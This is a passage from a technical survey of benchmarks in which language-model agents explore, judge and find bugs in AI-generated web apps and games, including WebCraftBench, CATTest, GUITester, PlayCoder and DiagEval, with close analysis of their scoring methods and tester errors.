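In the first stage, a program based on the coverage tool Istanbul inserts a counter for every JavaScript statement in the app. In simplified form, the delete handler from the to-do page in the first section would become:

```
button.addEventListener("click", () => {
  count[7]++;
  button.closest("li").remove();
});
```

Each time the handler runs, counter 7 goes up by one. The share of counters above zero is the app's statement coverage so far.

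In the second stage, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 explores the app through Playwright, with instructions to find its functions and test boundary conditions. The agent receives a simplified description of the page but not the source code or the acceptance criteria. If three actions in a row add no coverage, the program collects the code that hasn't run and sends it to a separate model, which writes suggestions in plain language. The program then adds these suggestions to the agent's context.

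On the to-do page, suppose the agent deletes an original item and then clicks around without effect. The function that adds items hasn't run, so the second model might suggest adding an item. The agent does so, and coverage reaches 100 percent. The fault appears only if the agent then deletes the item it just added, but no unused code remains to prompt the second model to suggest that.

The suggestions also give the agent knowledge that a visitor wouldn't have. With a hint, it may find a hard-to-find feature, and the app may seem easier to use than it is.

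The agent stops when it considers the testing complete or after 100 steps, regardless of the code coverage reached. *UXBench* (2026), which evaluates critiques of web pages, has a stricter rule. If its agent tries to finish before it has met set goals for pages, screen sizes, controls and states, the program prompts it to continue while steps remain.

In the third stage, a program condenses the record. It removes scripts, styles and changeable attributes from each saved page, replaces clock times with placeholders, and then merges each set of identical pages into one state. The states and the actions connecting them form a graph that gives the judges an overview of the session.

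The rule for merging pages can matter a lot. In *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied six rules to the pages one automatic tester had saved from a single app, and got between 6 and 3,774 states. When the states also guided that tester, its average code coverage over six apps ranged from 39 to 54 percent, depending on the rule. In WebCraftBench, the graph only organises the evidence for the judges, so a poor rule can't misdirect the agent.

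In the fourth stage, language models score the app from the record in three ways:

- **Aesthetics.** The judges see up to five screenshots.
- **Usability.** The judges read the full list of actions and the graph.
- **Requirement alignment.** A judging agent searches the record and decides whether the app meets each acceptance criterion. It must cite evidence, and a function counts only if the record shows it working.

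For aesthetics and usability, one model call lists strengths and another lists defects. A final judge checks both lists against the evidence and gives a score. It does this five times, and the program averages the middle three scores.

The three scores vary by different amounts, so the program standardises each one before combining them:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores being compared. The overall score is the average of the three standardised scores, so aesthetics counts for a third.

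### Exploring first and scoring later

An agent that doesn't know the criteria can find faults that nobody thought to list, but it may never try something the criteria cover. The usability judge ignores paths that the agent didn't test, but the alignment judge can't pass a function without seeing it work, so it may fail a working function that the agent never tried. This can't have been very common, because the apps passed 93.7 percent of the functional criteria on average. Liu and colleagues don't report whether people agreed with those verdicts.

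A saved record also lets researchers change the judge without repeating the exploration. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order, although the average usability score rose from 60 to 76. Both judges used the same agent's records, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent explored well.

*Cookie-Bench* also explores without a checklist and leaves the final scores until the end. Its researchers tested the effects of interaction and of late scoring, but they didn't try a version with a checklist. Four models built sites for 132 requests, and people ranked the four sites for each request. The researchers then checked how often each version of their evaluator ordered a pair of sites as people had:

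| Evidence for the judge | Overall ranking | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| Source code only | 53.8% | 29.5% |
| Code and one screenshot | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| Full evaluator, with video of an agent using the site | 61.6% | 52.9% |
| Full evaluator, but scoring at every step | 40.6% | 35.2% |

Interaction helped much more with functionality than with the overall ranking. The functionality figures are low partly because people gave pass-or-fail marks, which often produce ties, and the evaluator had to match those ties too. Scoring at every step made the results much worse. The researchers attribute this to an early verdict biasing how the judge interprets later evidence. But that version's 40.6 percent is worse than guessing would do if there were few ties, so it may have had other problems.

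*Cookie-Bench* doesn't measure how much of a site its agent has explored. The agent can stop before it reaches its step limit. Its instructions are to try three to five elements from any group of similar ones, to assume that logins and file uploads work, and not to test extreme inputs.

The main example in *Cookie-Bench* is a Super Mario game. A judge that read the code and saw the opening screen gave it 8 out of 8 for functionality. After the agent played it, the score fell to 7 on the grounds that Mario couldn't jump far enough to cross the first gap. The published log of 27 actions gives little support for this. The agent pressed the jump key only twice, once to test it and once to avoid an enemy, and the log ends with the agent at the edge of the gap, still preparing to jump. The agent also pressed each key separately, but in most platform games a player has to hold the direction key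 while jumping. The game may well have been fine, in which case the first score was more accurate.

### What the guidance added

To test the coverage guidance, Liu and colleagues ran the agent with and without it on 360 apps built by Claude Opus 5:

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Apps with 100% coverage | 38 | 52 |
| Apps below 90% | 139 | 99 |
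| Apps below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The improvement is small because the agent already reached most of the code without guidance. The apps were fairly simple, and the researchers expect guidance to help more with complex ones. Function coverage is also a lenient measure, since a function counts as covered once it is called, even if half of its statements never run.

The apps below 70 percent usually had a fault that blocked further exploration, such as an error on the opening page. Low coverage can therefore be a sign of a broken app as well as a poor tester, and it took manual inspection to tell which. (*DiagEval* tries to automate that decision.)

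The experiment measured only coverage, not whether the guided agent found more faults or whether its scores agreed better with people's preferences. The guidance may therefore have made little difference to the verdicts.

### Code that runs and features that work

Testers that cover more code don't reliably find more faults. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* compared several kinds of automatic tester on six web apps and found no strong correlation between code coverage and failures revealed. Coverage is also a poor measure of how many different screens a tester has seen. On one app, two testers ran 35 and 37 percent of the code, but one reached 27 percent of the known states and the other 42 percent.

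*Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for apps that run in a text window. The method with the highest coverage used a language model to choose the inputs and work out how to start each app. It found a real crash in 9.0 percent of its runs, while random input did so in 15.2 percent with slightly lower coverage. Random input was much faster, so it tried far more actions in the same ten minutes. Per action, the language model found over ten times as many crashes. Peng and colleagues suggest that coverage is a poor guide partly because a crash ends the session, leaving less chance to reach other code.

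Code can also run without working correctly, as the to-do page illustrates. And because coverage measures only the code that exists, an app missing half of the requested features can still reach 100 percent. WebCraftBench relies on its judges and acceptance criteria to catch both problems.

An alternative is to measure how much of the request the tests cover, instead of how much of the code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests guided by this measure found over 30 percent more faults than tests guided by code coverage.

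*WebRISE* (2026) also starts from the request. For each of its 442 tasks, a contract lists the states the page should have and the transitions between them, about 12 per task. In one transition, the visitor unticks the only selected item in a shopping cart, which should reduce the total to zero and disable the checkout button. One generated page changed the tick box but kept the old total and left the checkout button active. A tester could run all the code for the tick box without noticing the error.

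An agent works out how to perform each transition on the page. Judges then check a log of changes to the page's structure and compare screenshots from before and after. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Pass:** the agent completed the action and every check succeeded.
- **Fail:** a check failed.
- **Blocked:** the agent couldn't complete the action within its step limit.
- **Skipped:** the program couldn't restore the starting state, usually because an earlier transition had failed.

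Only passes count toward the score. The four labels help a developer locate a fault, but one early fault can still make a page lose credit for all the transitions that depend on it. A "blocked" result can also come from the agent's own mistakes.

To test the method, the researchers put 25 faults into pages that had passed their contracts. The contracts detected 16 of them. WebGen-Bench-style tests detected 8 if any answer other than YES counted as a detection, and only 1 if the answer had to be NO. All 25 faults concerned the page's state, which the contracts were designed to check.

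In 13 cases, the contract caught a fault after every WebGen-Bench test had returned YES. One prize wheel kept only the latest prize in its list of winnings. On another page, editing one saved link corrupted the addresses of the others. Judging by the published counts, the WebGen-Bench tests also flagged 5 pages whose faults the contracts missed, so neither method can replace the other.

Free exploration has an advantage over contracts because a contract can't cover behaviour that its author didn't foresee. This limitation will matter more if developers also train models on contracts, as *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) does.

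### Looks and usability

Liu and colleagues had 17 models build an app for each of the 369 requests. Claude Opus 5 came first overall and in usability, GPT-5.6 Sol led in aesthetics, and Kimi K3 led in requirement alignment. Tencent's own Hy4 preview came fifth, or sixth when Gemini was the judge.

Because WebCraftBench scores every app on both aesthetics and usability, the researchers could check whether good-looking apps are also easy to use, a question that UI-Bench and *From Prompt to Product* left open. The correlation between the two scores was 0.85 across the 17 models' averages, but only 0.36 across individual apps. Averaging over hundreds of apps removes most of the differences between individual apps, so the higher correlation mainly reflects stronger models doing better at both.

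Screenshots may therefore be enough to rank models roughly, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular app is easy to use. A correlation of 0.36 means differences in looks account for about 13 percent of the variation in usability. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because random errors in the judges' scores weaken the correlation measured across individual apps.

A model's rankings in aesthetics and usability don't always match. MiniMax M3 was close to average in aesthetics but last in usability. *WebRISE* reports a more extreme case. Pages that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B built from requests with a written outline of the layout scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality but passed only 15.5 percent of their transitions.

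### Agreement with 197 votes

Liu and colleagues compared WebCraftBench with human preferences on 197 pairs of apps from the internal voting site, separate from the 369 requests. The benchmark's ranking matched people's preference in 168 pairs, or 85.3 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

| Difference between the two overall scores | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
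| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

The size of the difference is therefore a useful guide to how much to trust a verdict. A developer could accept the verdicts with large differences and have people check the close ones.

The 85.3 percent is agreement with corrected votes. Six annotators reviewed every original vote and corrected those they considered careless, and two more people checked a fifth of the results. The paper doesn't report how many votes changed. The gap between experts and the original votes in WebDevJudge suggests that such corrections can make a large difference.

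The researchers also didn't test a code-only judge on the same 197 pairs, so the result doesn't show how much the exploration contributed. GPT-4.1 scored 83.5 percent on the WebDevJudge pairs that had a winner. Those pairs had different pages and labels, but the score shows that a judge can sometimes match the labels this closely without clicking anything.

Outsiders can't run the missing comparison because Tencent has released neither the data nor the code. It cites business confidentiality and the risk that the requests would leak into models' training data. Keeping the requests secret protects the benchmark, but it also prevents others from checking the corrected votes or testing whether Tencent's models had an advantage on requests from its own site.

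### The polished app that crashed

Among the 50 pairs with a difference of at least 0.75, the human vote matched WebCraftBench's ranking in all but one. That pair consisted of a polished-looking game that crashed soon after the player entered the main game and a plainer Sudoku that worked. The person voted for the game that crashed, while WebCraftBench ranked the Sudoku higher.

Liu and colleagues point out that the vote doesn't show how the person weighed looks against function. The voter may have chosen based on the opening screen and never seen the crash. Or they may have seen it and still preferred the first app, perhaps as a better start for further work. The vote could also have been a careless one that the reviewers missed. A record of the voter's clicks would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't provide one.

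A vote shows which app someone preferred after using both for as long as they liked, possibly only a few seconds. It is a reasonable measure of first impressions but weaker evidence that an app works, unless the voter first had to complete a task, as the raters in *From Prompt to Product* did.

This case shows a risk in using votes as the target for an automatic evaluator. Giving more weight to aesthetics could have made the evaluator agree with the voters, but it would then have recommended the game that crashed. One case in 50 doesn't show that voters generally ignore broken features, and the paper doesn't describe the other 28 disagreements.

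## Finding bugs and edge cases: CATTest

Unlike a tester checking a list of features, a tester looking for bugs has to decide what to try and notice when something is wrong without an expected result to compare it with. For the to-do page from the first section, "a visitor can delete an item" is an obvious feature to list, but few people would think to list deleting a newly added item.

Measuring how well a tester finds bugs is also harder. Researchers can check a checklist answer against the right one, but nobody has a complete list of an app's bugs, so they have to compile one before they can tell what a tester missed. Compiling the bugs was the most laborious part of building CATTest, a benchmark posted in August 2026 and described in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*.

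### 102 apps and 190 bugs

CATTest has 102 web apps in nine categories, including games, shops and 3D displays. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the requests and made them longer over several rounds, and people then edited them. The average request covers about 43 separate things a user should be able to do, compared with 30 in WebGen-Bench.

Claude Code, also running on Opus 4.6, built each app in one attempt. The researchers didn't plant any bugs, because they wanted the kind that AI systems make by themselves. They chose a strong builder because, in trials with weaker ones, many apps didn't start, and any tester can spot that.

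They then compiled the list of bugs in rounds:

1. People used each app and wrote down what went wrong.
2. For each reported bug, a person tried to reproduce it by hand, and Claude Code looked for a cause in the source code.
3. Eight models tested the apps in CATJudge, the researchers' testing program, and their reports went through the same check.
4. The researchers repeated the process until every new report was a false alarm or a duplicate.

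The models found many bugs that people had missed. The researchers removed borderline cases by rewriting unclear requirements and fixing tiny faults in the code, such as an element a few pixels out of place. The final list has 190 bugs in 79 of the apps, and the other 23 apps count as clean. Claude Code was told not to run the code it wrote, so the share of clean apps is a poor measure of how well it does when it tests its own work.

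Pooling reports stops when these testers find nothing new. A bug they all miss stays off the list, and if a later tester finds it, the correct report counts as a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that some bugs are probably missing and expect the list to grow.

### Scoring a bug report

CATTest gives a tester two scores for each app:

recall score = known bugs found / all known bugs

precision score = reports that match a known bug / all reports

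Suppose an app has four known bugs and a tester files five reports. Two of the reports describe the same known bug in different words, a third describes another known bug, and the last two don't match any known bug. The tester found two of the four bugs, so its recall is 0.5. Three of its five reports match a known bug, so its precision is 0.6.

Clean apps need a special rule because they have no bugs to find. A tester that reports nothing about a clean app gets 1 on both scores, and one that reports anything gets 0. Reporting nothing about a buggy app also gets 0 on both. The overall scores are averages over the 102 apps, multiplied by 100.

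Gemini 3 Flash checks whether each report matches a known bug. A report matches if it describes the same problem, or if one problem caused the other. In a 3D building viewer, for example, the known bug was that users could only delete measurements all at once. A report that a style setting made the individual delete buttons unclickable counted as a match. Gemini's results agreed with a person's decisions about 97 percent of the time.

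The tester also passes or fails each app as a whole, and has to fail it if it reports any bug.

### One model, three ways of testing

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 test the apps in three ways. In the standard version of CATJudge, the model got a first screenshot and a document from the builder describing the app's features and main variables. It then had up to 250 turns, in which it could write short Playwright programs to operate the page and see the output and a new screenshot. In the second version, it could only control the mouse and keyboard. In the third, it ran in Claude Code and read the source code without opening a browser.

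The pass/fail counts below follow from the published precision and recall for buggy apps, by the same calculation as for WebDevJudge-Unit. The last two rows of the table leave out the clean apps:

| | Writing browser code | Mouse and keyboard | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall score | 42.6 | 32.9 | 35.9 |
| Precision score | 38.3 | 27.8 | 10.6 |
| Buggy apps flagged, out of 79 | 74 | 75 | 78 |
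| Clean apps flagged, out of 23 | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| Pass/fail accuracy | 83.3% | 82.4% | 76.5% |
| Known bugs found, average buggy app | 41% | 31% | 46% |
| Reports that match, average buggy app | 36% | 25% | 14% |

The reader flagged 101 of the 102 apps, including every clean one. It was right about 78 apps, one fewer than if it had called every app broken. In WebDevJudge, readers that were asked about one feature at a time mostly made the opposite error, by passing broken features. A reader's bias may therefore depend on whether it has to confirm that something works or look for faults.

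The recall scores understate how well the reader found bugs. A tester gets a full mark for each clean app in which it reports no bugs, and the browser-code tester earned 11 of these marks while the reader earned none. In the buggy apps, the reader found a slightly larger share of the known bugs, 46 percent compared with the browser-code tester's 41 percent. But only about one in seven of the reader's reports matched a known bug, so a developer would have to investigate many false alarms to find the real bugs. The browser mainly helped the tester check suspected bugs.

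The reader's five-point lead is uncertain because the reader tested the apps only once, and the browser-code tester's recall had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over five runs. The matching rule may also have helped the reader, because a tester that files many reports has more chances of a match. On the other hand, all eight models that contributed to the bug list, including Opus 4.7, had tested in a browser, so the list could be missing real bugs that only a code reader would notice.

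Besides using the app, the browser-code tester could also download the page's code, and it relied heavily on the builder's document. Without the document, its recall score fell from an average of 40.6 to 27.2.

The mouse-and-keyboard tester was almost as accurate as the browser-code tester at judging whether apps passed or failed, but it was worse at identifying the bugs. It also took 13.9 minutes and cost about $3.05 per app, compared with 9.1 minutes and $1.77 for browser code. One short program can carry out a series of actions, while a tester using the mouse and keyboard often needs a separate model call for each action.

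A model can also correctly fail an app for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.4 flagged 74 of the 79 buggy apps, the same number as Opus 4.7, but its recall score was only 17.6. Of the 17 models tested in the standard version, only the three Claude models were more accurate than calling every app broken would have been. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may no longer represent the best available.

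### Where edge cases hide

An edge case is a situation at the limits of what a program's author had in mind. Testers look for them in several places:

- Boundary inputs, such as an empty field, a very long text or a negative number. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUITester*, describe an Android app that saved Liverpool's longitude of −2.97794 without the minus sign, which puts the city in the North Sea.
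- Unusual orders of action or unusual gestures. In a CATTest diagram editor, a user who drags a box and releases the mouse over the side panel finds that the box keeps following the cursor.
- Repeated clicks. Pressing "Book" twice in quick succession shouldn't make two bookings.
- Timing. In a CATTest shooting game, pausing during the countdown between two waves of enemies doesn't stop the countdown, and the pause screen then stays stuck.
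- State left over from earlier steps. In another CATTest game, the boss's bullets are still flying when the next round begins.

CATJudge's instructions are to try normal use first, then empty, extreme and special-character inputs, and to check that the page updates correctly after each change. They don't cover unusual gestures or bad timing. In the diagram editor, Opus 4.7 ran 32 browser programs, but only four included a mouse drag, and all four drags stayed inside the drawing area. It found one of the four known bugs. It also noticed that "Delete Node" did nothing, but didn't find out why. The delete function worked, but clicking a box didn't select it, so there was nothing to delete.

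Some states are hard to reach by playing. In the game with the leftover bullets, the boss appears only after two minutes. GPT-5.5 downloaded the page's code, added a helper that could read and change the game's hidden variables, and set the clock to 119.95 seconds. The boss appeared within a third of a second. GPT-5.5 then used the helper to defeat the boss and saw the bullets carry over into the next round. This shortcut saves a lot of time, but it can create states that never occur in normal play, so the tester has to consider whether a player could encounter the bug.

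A tester can reach the right state and still misjudge what it finds. On a countdown timer made of flipping cards, every card showed two digits instead of one. Opus 4.7 noticed the extra digits but decided that it had caught the cards mid-flip, and passed the app.

It made the opposite error on a gardening shop with no known bugs. It flagged the cart for still showing seven items on the confirmation page, the stock for not falling after a sale, and the page for shortening long product names. None of this violated the builder's document. A real shop would need to update its stock, though, so the app is bug-free only by the standard of that document.

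### Agents that work around bugs

Many GUI agents learn to complete tasks, which can make them poor at finding bugs. If a button doesn't respond, they look for another route to the goal and never report the fault. Gao and colleagues call this goal-oriented masking. They also found that agents often attribute app failures to their own clicking. Earlier sections described the opposite error, false fails, in which agents attributed their own mistakes to the app.

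To measure the problem, they collected 26 real bugs in 12 Android apps from public GitHub reports. They wrote 143 tasks that lead an agent to these bugs without mentioning them. The bugs are of three types: a control does nothing, an action has the wrong result, or a link leads to the wrong place. These types come from *GUI Testing Arena* (2024), an earlier benchmark that scores agents separately on planning tests, carrying them out and detecting defects.

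Their own system, GUITester, divides the work among four agents:

- A planner adds small experiments to the ordinary steps of a task. It may try another route to the same function, enter a boundary input, or check that a control changes state as it should.
- An executor taps and types.
- A monitor examines the screen after every action. If anything looks wrong, it stops the current step so that the executor can't work around the problem.
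- A reflector reviews the screenshots, with the executor's taps marked on them, and decides whether the app or the agent was at fault.

Gao and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for tasks flagged as containing a bug. The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scored 23.0 percent in a single run. GUITester scored 32.2 percent with the same model as its executor. It found more bugs, raising recall from 17 to 28 percent, but its reports were no more reliable, since precision (calculated from the published figures) stayed at about 37 percent.

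The often-quoted F1 of 48.9 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for UI-TARS alone, counts a bug as found if any of three runs found it. A developer who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which of the three runs was right.

Some of the gain may come from stronger models rather than the division of work. GUITester's planner, monitor and reflector ran on GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-Plus, while the UI-TARS baseline was a single small model. Every task in the benchmark also has a bug, so it can't measure how often GUITester would report a bug in an app that works.

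GUITester detected 44 percent of bugs triggered by a single action and 19 percent of those that needed several actions. The to-do fault would belong to the second group. In one of the harder cases, a user creates a note, writes in it and saves it. Every step appears to succeed, but the note is missing from the list afterwards.

GUITester also found bugs in released apps. Its planner had it search for "@#$%" in the Fox News app, which returned unrelated stories instead of showing a "no results" message. But it reported a Zillow article as broken because the page took longer than three seconds to load. Waiting longer would prevent some of these false alarms but slow down testing, and it could hide faults that are visible only for a moment.

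### Thinking of the right test

CATTest and GUITester measure the whole search for bugs at once. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated thinking of a test from carrying it out. They used Lovable to build 100 web apps, and people wrote and ran a checklist for each. Of the 1,750 checklist items, 448 failed.

An agent first writes its own checklist from the request, without seeing the app. A second agent then tests each item in a browser. Another model then matches the first agent's items with the human ones. Any broken feature missing from the agent's list counts as a missed bug.

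All ten models covered less than 70 percent of the human items. They did best on ordinary functions, covering 76 to 83 percent, but covered only 40 to 54 percent of what Kong and colleagues call constraints. These are rules that stop a program from accepting invalid or conflicting input, such as two bookings for the same meeting room at the same time. Requests seldom state these rules, so a tester has to think of them.

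Kong and colleagues then gave four of the models the human checklist. The table shows the two that did best, with precision and recall for items flagged as broken:

| | GPT-5.1, own list | GPT-5.1, human list | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own list | Claude Sonnet 4.5, human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 25.8% | 47.0% | 32.1% | 61.0% |
| Recall | 33.3% | 63.4% | 19.7% | 47.4% |
| F1 | 26.4% | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% |
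| F1, constraints only | 26.9% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 66.7% |

The human list roughly doubled F1 overall and almost tripled Sonnet's F1 for constraints. So for edge cases, thinking of a test seems harder than running it. For example, once someone has thought of booking the same room twice, it's easy to try and the result is usually obvious.

Even the better scores are modest. An agent that marked every item on the human list as broken would be useless to a developer, but it would have an F1 of about 41 percent, because about 26 percent of the items are broken. That is higher than any model scored when using its own list.

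More browser calls didn't guarantee better results. GPT-5.2 made 62 per app and found 25 percent of the broken items, while GPT-5.1 made 23 and found 33 percent. According to Kong and colleagues, agents often mistook slow loading for a fault, as GUITester did. The agents also tended to pass an item when they saw no clear evidence either way, which may explain many of the missed bugs.

### Games that run but can't be played

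Many bugs in games never cause an error message. *PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Flappy Bird game written by GPT-4o-mini. The player steers a bird between pipes, and the game should end when the bird hits one. In this version, the bird flies through the pipes and the game never ends. The program runs without crashing, so a test that only looks for crashes would pass it.

Their benchmark, PlayEval, uses 43 existing programs with graphical interfaces, including games, text editors and media players. The AI system gets the surrounding code and a description of one missing function, usually an important one such as the main loop of a game, and writes that function. The code must first run, then pass unit tests, and finally the program must behave correctly when an agent uses it.

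The agent, PlayTester, works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. It tries to win games and, in other programs, to use as many features as possible. In the number puzzle 2048, for example, it slides the tiles to the right and checks that two 2s merge into a 4 and that the score goes up. It takes a screenshot one second after each action. This delay is fine for 2048, which waits for the player, but slow for Flappy Bird.

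These are the shares of Python functions for which at least one of three attempts passed each stage:

| Stage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| Also passes unit tests | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| Also behaves correctly in use | 9.9% | 6.9% |

Unit tests account for most of the drop from the first row to the last, which Peng and colleagues emphasise. Using the program removed about another 3 percentage points for each model, or a quarter to a third of the functions that had passed the unit tests. Small differences in the paper's results need some caution because one method scores higher on the third stage than on the second (4.8 against 4.7 percent), which should be impossible if every attempt has to pass the stages in order.

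Three engineers checked 200 of PlayTester's verdicts, 100 passes and 100 fails. Peng and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 16 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If "positive" means that the program worked, 16 of the fails and 5 of the passes were wrong. The scores for the last stage would then be somewhat too low.

The researchers also used PlayTester to improve the code. In their PlayCoder system, one agent writes the function, PlayTester reports what went wrong, and another agent repairs it, for up to six rounds. With GPT-5-mini, the share of Python functions that behaved correctly rose from 5.2 to 9.8 percent. With the repair agent but without feedback from using the program, the share was only 5.3 percent, even though nearly as many functions ran. This suggests that feedback from use helped fix faults the other checks had missed.

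But PlayTester also gave the final grade. The repairs stop as soon as it passes a function, so a function that it wrongly passes still counts as a success. The engineers did their check before the repair experiments, so it doesn't show how often such errors occurred. People would have to play the repaired programs to find out.

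## When a test fails, is the app or the tester at fault: DiagEval

When a GUI agent reports that a button doesn't work, the button may be broken or the agent may have clicked beside it. In the AppEvalPilot retest from *DiagEval* (May 2026), well over half of the reported failures were in features that worked. The paper is mainly about a method for investigating such failures. After a failed test, a second model studies the record of the attempt and has the agent run a few follow-up tests, chosen to show whether the app or the agent was at fault.

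### One failed path among many

*DiagEval* treats an app as a graph. Each point is a state of the interface, such as a to-do list with four items, and each arrow is an action that leads to another state. A feature works if at least one path leads from the starting state to the goal, such as the same list without the fourth item.

A single failed test doesn't show whether the app is broken or the tester made a mistake, because a test run follows only one path through the app. A successful run proves that a working path exists, but a failed run rules out only the path the agent took.

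But a success shows whether the app or the tester was at fault only if the agent actually reached the goal. For example, AppEvalPilot had not reached the goal when it passed a playlist with too few songs.

The definition of a working feature also lets some bugs through. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an app's "Clear Completed" button doesn't remove completed tasks. If a user can delete those tasks one at a time, the feature still counts as working because a path to the goal exists, unless the test specifically requires the button.

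One case in *DiagEval* raises the same doubt. The dashboard of a task-management app showed six tasks, but the agent saw only four in the list called "All Tasks". A later attempt added up the tasks under three status filters and confirmed that there were six. The list could still have a bug, unless the other two tasks were further down the page.

### Why agents fail working features

*DiagEval* lists four sources of uncertainty about a failed run:

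- Imperfect grounding: the agent chooses the wrong element or misses the right one.
- Incomplete observation: what the agent needs is off the screen or inside a closed menu.
- Reasoning hallucination: the agent misreads what it sees, or blames the app for its own failed action.
- Runtime instability: a temporary problem, such as a network timeout, blocks a path that normally works.

The software between the agent and the app can also be at fault. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined 40 GitHub projects and confirmed 335 failures caused by the tools agents use to observe and operate an interface. If such a tool describes the screen wrongly, the agent may make a sensible decision that cannot work, and trying again with the same tool may not help.

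*ARIA* (2026), a study of agents that test a car's touchscreen system, shows that an agent can readily blame the system under test. A single agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a fault in 23 of 30 scenarios, but only 5 had one. It tended to report a fault when it couldn't operate a control or ended up on an unexpected screen. Sometimes it performed an action correctly, lost track of what it had done and concluded that the system had misbehaved.

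*SpecOps* (2026), which covers the testing of AI agents, found that test scripts written by language models reported their own scripting errors as bugs in the agent under test. AutoGPT, an agent built to complete tasks, made the opposite mistake. It treated the tested agent's error messages as problems to solve and didn't report them.

### Three kinds of follow-up

DiagEval accepts every pass from the first run. When a test fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a shortened record of the run and decides why it failed, whether to try again and, if so, from which step. The model is told that the agent's notes describe what the agent meant to do, so an optimistic note after a click doesn't prove that the click worked.

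The system then drafts five follow-up plans, called probes, and selects three. It starts with the one it expects to reveal the most about the cause. There are three types:

- Type A looks for another way to do the same thing, such as a different button or a keyboard shortcut.
- Type B reveals more of the interface by scrolling, opening menus or visiting other pages.
- Type C repeats the action under the same or nearly the same conditions, to see whether the failure is stable.

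The main example uses a site where people vote on posts. The agent's task is to click the upvote button for a post in a particular subreddit, a forum on one topic. The agent searched the home page and failed, and a plain retry took essentially the same route and failed again. DiagEval attributed the failure to incomplete observation and sent the agent to look elsewhere. The agent then clicked the button and saw the count rise from 1,500 to 1,501.

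In another case, the agent had to test an animation's pause button, but the animation always finished before the agent could press it. The successful probe first set the animation to repeat forever. Plain retries would probably all have been too late.

Probes were most successful when the diagnosis was incomplete observation. They rescued 75.0 percent of the wrongly failed features with that diagnosis on WebDevJudge-Unit (the 502 tasks from Li and colleagues) and 60.3 percent on the 429 test cases from RealDevBench. So scrolling down or opening a menu may be a good first response to a failed test.

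### From failed probes to a verdict

The system keeps a score p between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evidence points to a broken app. After a failed probe, the new score is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)g)

Here g is the assumed chance that the probe fails even though the app works. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, with the added assumption that a broken app fails every probe. The value of g is 0.6 for type A, 0.5 for type B and 0.4 for type C. A failed repeat therefore counts most heavily against the app. Starting from a neutral score of 0.5, it gives

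p′ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.714

The system blames the app once the score reaches 0.7, so one failed repeat is enough. One failure of the other types is not, but any two failures are:

| Failed probes, starting from 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| One of type A | 0.625 |
| One of type B | 0.667 |
| One of type C | 0.714 |
| Two of type A | 0.735 |
| Type A, then type B | 0.769 |
| Type B, then type C | 0.833 |

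A successful probe ends the investigation with a pass, whatever the score, even though one success is not conclusive under the scoring formula. The formula assumes that a probe succeeds 60 percent of the time if the app works and appears to succeed 20 percent of the time if the app is broken. One success therefore lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25, a one-in-four chance that the feature is broken.

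The published rules also make it hard to reach the second round of probes that *DiagEval* reports. With a starting value of 0.5, a second failure always ends the investigation before the first round has used its three probes. Yet the second round changed at least 22 verdicts on WebDevJudge-Unit and 27 on RealDevBench.

Two worked examples in the paper's appendix suggest how this could happen. In the first, a video editor's upload button doesn't respond. Three probes fail and the score goes from 0.67 to 0.83 to 0.89, so the system kept probing after the score passed 0.7. In the second, the agent tried to adjust a picture's saturation before loading one. The model that examined the record attributed the failure to the agent, so the score started at 0.10. Three failed probes of any type can't raise that score to 0.7, and it would take six failed probes of type A to reach 0.704.

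The average scores are further evidence that the experiments departed from the published settings. After one round, the working features that the system still failed had an average score of about 0.87. Under the published settings, an investigation starts at 0.5 and stops once the score reaches 0.7, so it can't end above 0.83.

### What a second failure proves

*DiagEval* describes the values of g as scoring constants, not measured probabilities, and its retry experiment shows how different the real figures can be. On RealDevBench, the agent had wrongly failed 132 working features. A plain retry, which reruns the whole test from the beginning, corrected 43 of these verdicts. The other 89 features, or 67 percent, failed again, compared with the 40 percent assumed for a repeat. On WebDevJudge-Unit, 82 percent failed again. A type C probe is not identical to a plain retry, but it is similar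 enough for the gap to matter.

The agent had also correctly failed 73 broken features on RealDevBench. If all 73 would also have failed a retry, then 162 features would have failed twice, and 89 of them, slightly more than half, worked. A second failure adds little evidence that a feature is broken because the same agent tends to repeat the same mistake.

The score is still somewhat useful for ranking. After one round, a randomly chosen broken feature scores higher than a randomly chosen wrongly failed one 72 percent of the time on WebDevJudge-Unit and 62 percent of the time on RealDevBench. After two rounds, the figure is about 76 percent on both, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

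### Probes and plain retries

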